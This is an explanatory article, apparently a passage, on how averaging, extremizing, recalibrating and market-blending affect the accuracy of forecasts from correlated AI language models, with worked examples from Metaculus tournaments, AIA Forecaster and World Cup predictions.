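A crowd bias can also make the models' errors correlate while *b* is zero across all the matches. This happens if every model rates famous clubs 10 points too high and obscure clubs 10 points too low. Averaging the forecasts doesn't remove the bias in that case either. If *b* were calculated for famous clubs alone, it would be 10 points.

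### How many forecasters three models are worth

The *effective number* of forecasters is the number of independent ones whose average would vary as much as the average of the correlated group. From the formula, it is *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). For three models with the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro measured on Metaculus questions:

3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 3 ÷ 2.54 = 1.18

Spiro's article gives an effective number of about 1.3. Its formula, 1 ÷ [*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)ρ], can't be right, because it implies that correlated errors make an average *less* variable than independent ones. The figure 1.3 equals 1 ÷ 0.77, which is the effective number for infinitely many such models. Spiro is still right that asking three models is far from asking three independent forecasters.

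Averaging the forecasts still helps, even with an effective number of 1.2. From the published error correlations, Brier scores and average signed errors, we calculate that the average of the three models' forecasts would have scored about 0.150. The best single model scored 0.161, and the three models' individual scores averaged 0.175. Averaging an unlimited number of similar models would have brought the score to about 0.137, well behind the Metaculus community's 0.084.

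Much of the error that remains after combining the forecasts comes from luck rather than shared misconceptions, because unexpected outcomes affect all the models' forecasts. The three models' shared lean towards "yes" contributes only 0.012 of the remaining 0.150.

### Ten good bots and 274 assorted ones

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI forecasting bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points.

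The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave that outcome 60%, a score of −0.26 would mean that the bots gave it 59.8%, and a score of −12.08 would mean 53%.

How Metaculus chose the ten matters because the ten best bots on any set of questions will include some lucky ones. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the method for the spring round. Metaculus ranked the bots by their total score on 198 questions that the professionals didn't answer, then compared the top ten with the professionals on 99 other questions, where luck on the first set couldn't help them. Metaculus has used this method since early 2025, so it presumably chose the summer team the same way.

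In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. The formula above doesn't predict a decline, but it assumes all the forecasters are equally good. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts, so once weak bots outnumber strong ones, the team's forecast is roughly that of a weak bot. The extra bots also may not have added much variety, since Metaculus ran more than a third of the spring bots with the same prompt and different language models.

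So a small team of good bots is better than a large mixed one, but the tournament can't show whether either team has a crowd bias. The scores aren't reported separately for famous and obscure subjects, and the professionals might share any bias that the bots have. The professionals could also see and discuss each other's forecasts, which may have made their errors less independent.

### Averaging works only on disagreement

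For Brier scores, the benefit of averaging depends only on how much the forecasters disagree:

average score of the members − score of their average = average squared distance of the members from their average

If one forecaster says 0% and another says 100%, their Brier scores average 0.5 whatever happens, while their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The difference of 0.25 equals the squared distance of each forecast from 50%.

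At the 2026 World Cup, averaging the forecasts of the seven models in *LLM-SoccerArena* improved on the typical model's score by only 0.0047. Divided among the three possible results of a match, that gain implies that the models' probabilities typically differed from their average by about 4 percentage points. The averaged forecast was not significantly better or worse than any single model's.

The seven open-book models scored 0.511 on average two hours before kickoff. If averaging their forecasts improved the score by the same 0.0047, they would score about 0.506, compared with 0.498 for the closing odds. The closed-book forecasts were 0.037 worse than the closing odds, so averaging would have removed only about an eighth of that gap. The rest came from errors that the models largely shared.

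Schoenegger and colleagues tested combining forecasts from twelve different models in 2024. Many developers now also average repeated forecasts from one model, which vary because each attempt may search for different articles or reason differently. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that makes ten attempts at each question. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single attempt scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140, which implies that the attempts typically differed from their average by about 6.5 percentage points. On another set of questions, most of the gain came from the first five attempts.

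Alur and colleagues also asked a language model to read all ten attempts and give a final probability. This scored 0.1168, worse than the simple average, because the model gave outliers too much weight. The score improved to 0.1125 when they had the model identify disagreements, search for facts to resolve them, and replace the average only when it was highly confident. This method may correct a mistake made in three of the ten attempts, but if all ten overrate Brazil by the same amount, there is no disagreement to investigate.

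### Three corrections for a shared error

Forecasters can instead adjust the average after calculating it. They can subtract an error measured on past questions, push the probability away from 50% (known as *extremizing*), or blend it with a market price. The table shows each correction applied to two invented cases, one where the models overrate a famous club and one where they are too cautious about a strong favourite.

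| | Famous club | Strong favourite |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of winning | 55% | 80% |
| Average of the models | 65% | 70% |
| After subtracting the past error (+8 and −8 points) | 57% | 78% |
| After extremizing | 75% | 81% |
| After blending with an accurate market | 58% | 77% |

Extremizing works best for the cautious forecast, but it almost doubles the popularity bias. A correction that improves the overall score can therefore make a particular crowd bias worse.

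#### Subtracting the past error

Suppose the models gave famous clubs an average 63% chance of winning past matches, and those clubs won 55% of the time. The average error is +8 points, so subtracting it turns a new forecast of 65% into 57%. This can remove a bias that every model shares, because the correction comes from match results, not from other models.

However, the measured error is partly luck. A measurement from 100 past matches would typically be off by about 5 points. If biases of this kind are also usually about 5 points, the best guess is that only half of the measured error is bias, so the forecaster should subtract 4 points instead of 8.

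The past questions also have to resemble the new ones. Alur and colleagues tried several ways of learning a correction for their average of ten attempts, which scored 0.1140 uncorrected. *Platt scaling* stretches or shrinks each forecast's distance from 50% and can also shift every forecast up or down. *Isotonic regression* adjusts each part of the probability scale separately while keeping the forecasts in order.

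| Method | Learned from the same benchmark | Learned from another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

All three methods helped, but they helped less when the researchers learned the correction from a different set of questions. The most flexible method, isotonic regression, lost the largest share of its gain.

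None of these corrections depends on what a question is about. They adjust a 65% forecast the same way for Brazil as for Norway, so they can reduce the gap between famous and obscure teams only by shrinking all differences. A correction for popularity bias would need a measure of fame as well as the forecast.

#### Pushing forecasts away from 50%

To extremize a forecast, we convert it to odds and raise the odds to a power greater than one. Alur and colleagues use √3, or about 1.73, a value that Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. For the strong favourite:

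odds = 70 ÷ 30 = 2.33

2.33 to the power of 1.73 = 4.34

probability = 4.34 ÷ 5.34 = 81%

One reason to move an average forecast further from 50% is that the forecasters may have different evidence. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two people each find an independent clue that raises their own estimate to 70%. Someone who knew both clues would multiply the odds and get 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is 70%. If both people had read the same article, 70% would be correct. This reason is weaker for models that learned from similar text and search the same web.

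Alur and colleagues extremized forecasts because they found that language models hedge, giving perhaps 60% to an event that deserves 85%. They suspect that training on human preferences causes this. Extremizing with a power of √3 improved the score of their averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A power of 2.27 would have done slightly better, but they chose theirs in advance to avoid tailoring it to the benchmark. The superforecasters' combined forecasts were also too cautious and would have scored best with a power of 1.72, so averaging had not removed the excess caution from either people's or models' forecasts.

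Extremizing makes forecasts worse when they are already too extreme or on the wrong side of 50%. Spiro's three models gave forecasts that were too high in the middle of the range, and extremizing would have raised a 55% forecast to 59%.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result, and set a minimum and maximum probability. In the survey that accompanied the spring round, bot makers disagreed about whether extremizing and similar adjustments help.

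#### Blending with the market

A market price can correct a shared error if the traders don't have the same bias. Alur and colleagues estimated the best weights for their system and the market on two sets of questions.

| | ForecastBench market questions | Heavily traded markets |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster's score | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Market's score | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Weight on AIA Forecaster | 0.87 | 0.33 |
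| Blend's score | 0.079 | 0.106 |

In the heavily traded markets, the system was less accurate than the price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. The best blend gave the system about a third of the weight. In the football example, that blend is (65% + 2 × 55%) ÷ 3, or about 58%, which removes two-thirds of the models' error.

The estimated weight is uncertain, ranging from 0.12 to 0.47. The 1,610 forecasts covered only 322 questions, each asked on five dates, so they provide less independent evidence than forecasts on 1,610 separate questions would. The questions also exclude sport, where popularity bias might be easiest to find.

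Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing to their system's forecasts on the ForecastBench questions. But the score of 0.075 matches the version of the system that received the price as part of the question, while the version without the price scored 0.085. The system had probably used the price already, so blending it in again could hardly help. The same would apply to World Cup models that looked up the odds. The weight is also very uncertain (0.42 to 1.00) because there were only 76 questions.

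Blending can't remove a bias that the market shares. If the traders had also put the famous club at 65%, every blend would be 65%. A market with the opposite bias would help more. Bookmakers in Spain seem to have underestimated popular clubs' chances. If the price here were 52%, the blend would be 56%, closer to the true 55% than either forecast. Developers can't count on errors cancelling like this, so they need to check the price against results before relying on it.

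### When adding people helps

Spiro argues that adding AI models to a forecasting platform adds less diversity than adding people. If people's errors correlate at 0.2, the middle of the range he cites, ten people are equivalent to 3.6 independent forecasters, while ten models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.3. The comparison is approximate because the two correlations come from different tasks.

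Adding people's forecasts to the models' can improve accuracy even if the people are less accurate. Suppose the models' average typically misses by 10 points and the people's average by 15, with no overall bias in either. Giving the people some weight helps as long as the correlation between the two sets of errors is below 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67. With a correlation of 0.3, the best blend gives them 23% of the weight and typically misses by 9.3 points. Giving them half the weight would increase the typical miss to 10.2, worse than the models alone.

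Whether adding people's forecasts reduces a bias that models share depends on whether the people have it too. In Spiro's data from before ChatGPT's launch, people and models had the same average error on technology questions, so blending their forecasts would have left it unchanged. On health questions, where people's average error was close to zero, an equal blend would have cut the models' error from +0.12 to about +0.05. The groups are small, but they show why the same people might help with one subject and not another. Similarly, if models overrate England, adding forecasts from England fans would not reduce the bias, but adding forecasts from people who know the other teams well might.

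The people also need to forecast independently. Spiro warns that a crowd loses its diversity if its members consult the same few chatbots before forecasting. If 100 people each copied one of his three models, in roughly equal numbers, their average would be no better than the average of the three models, which has an effective number of 1.2.
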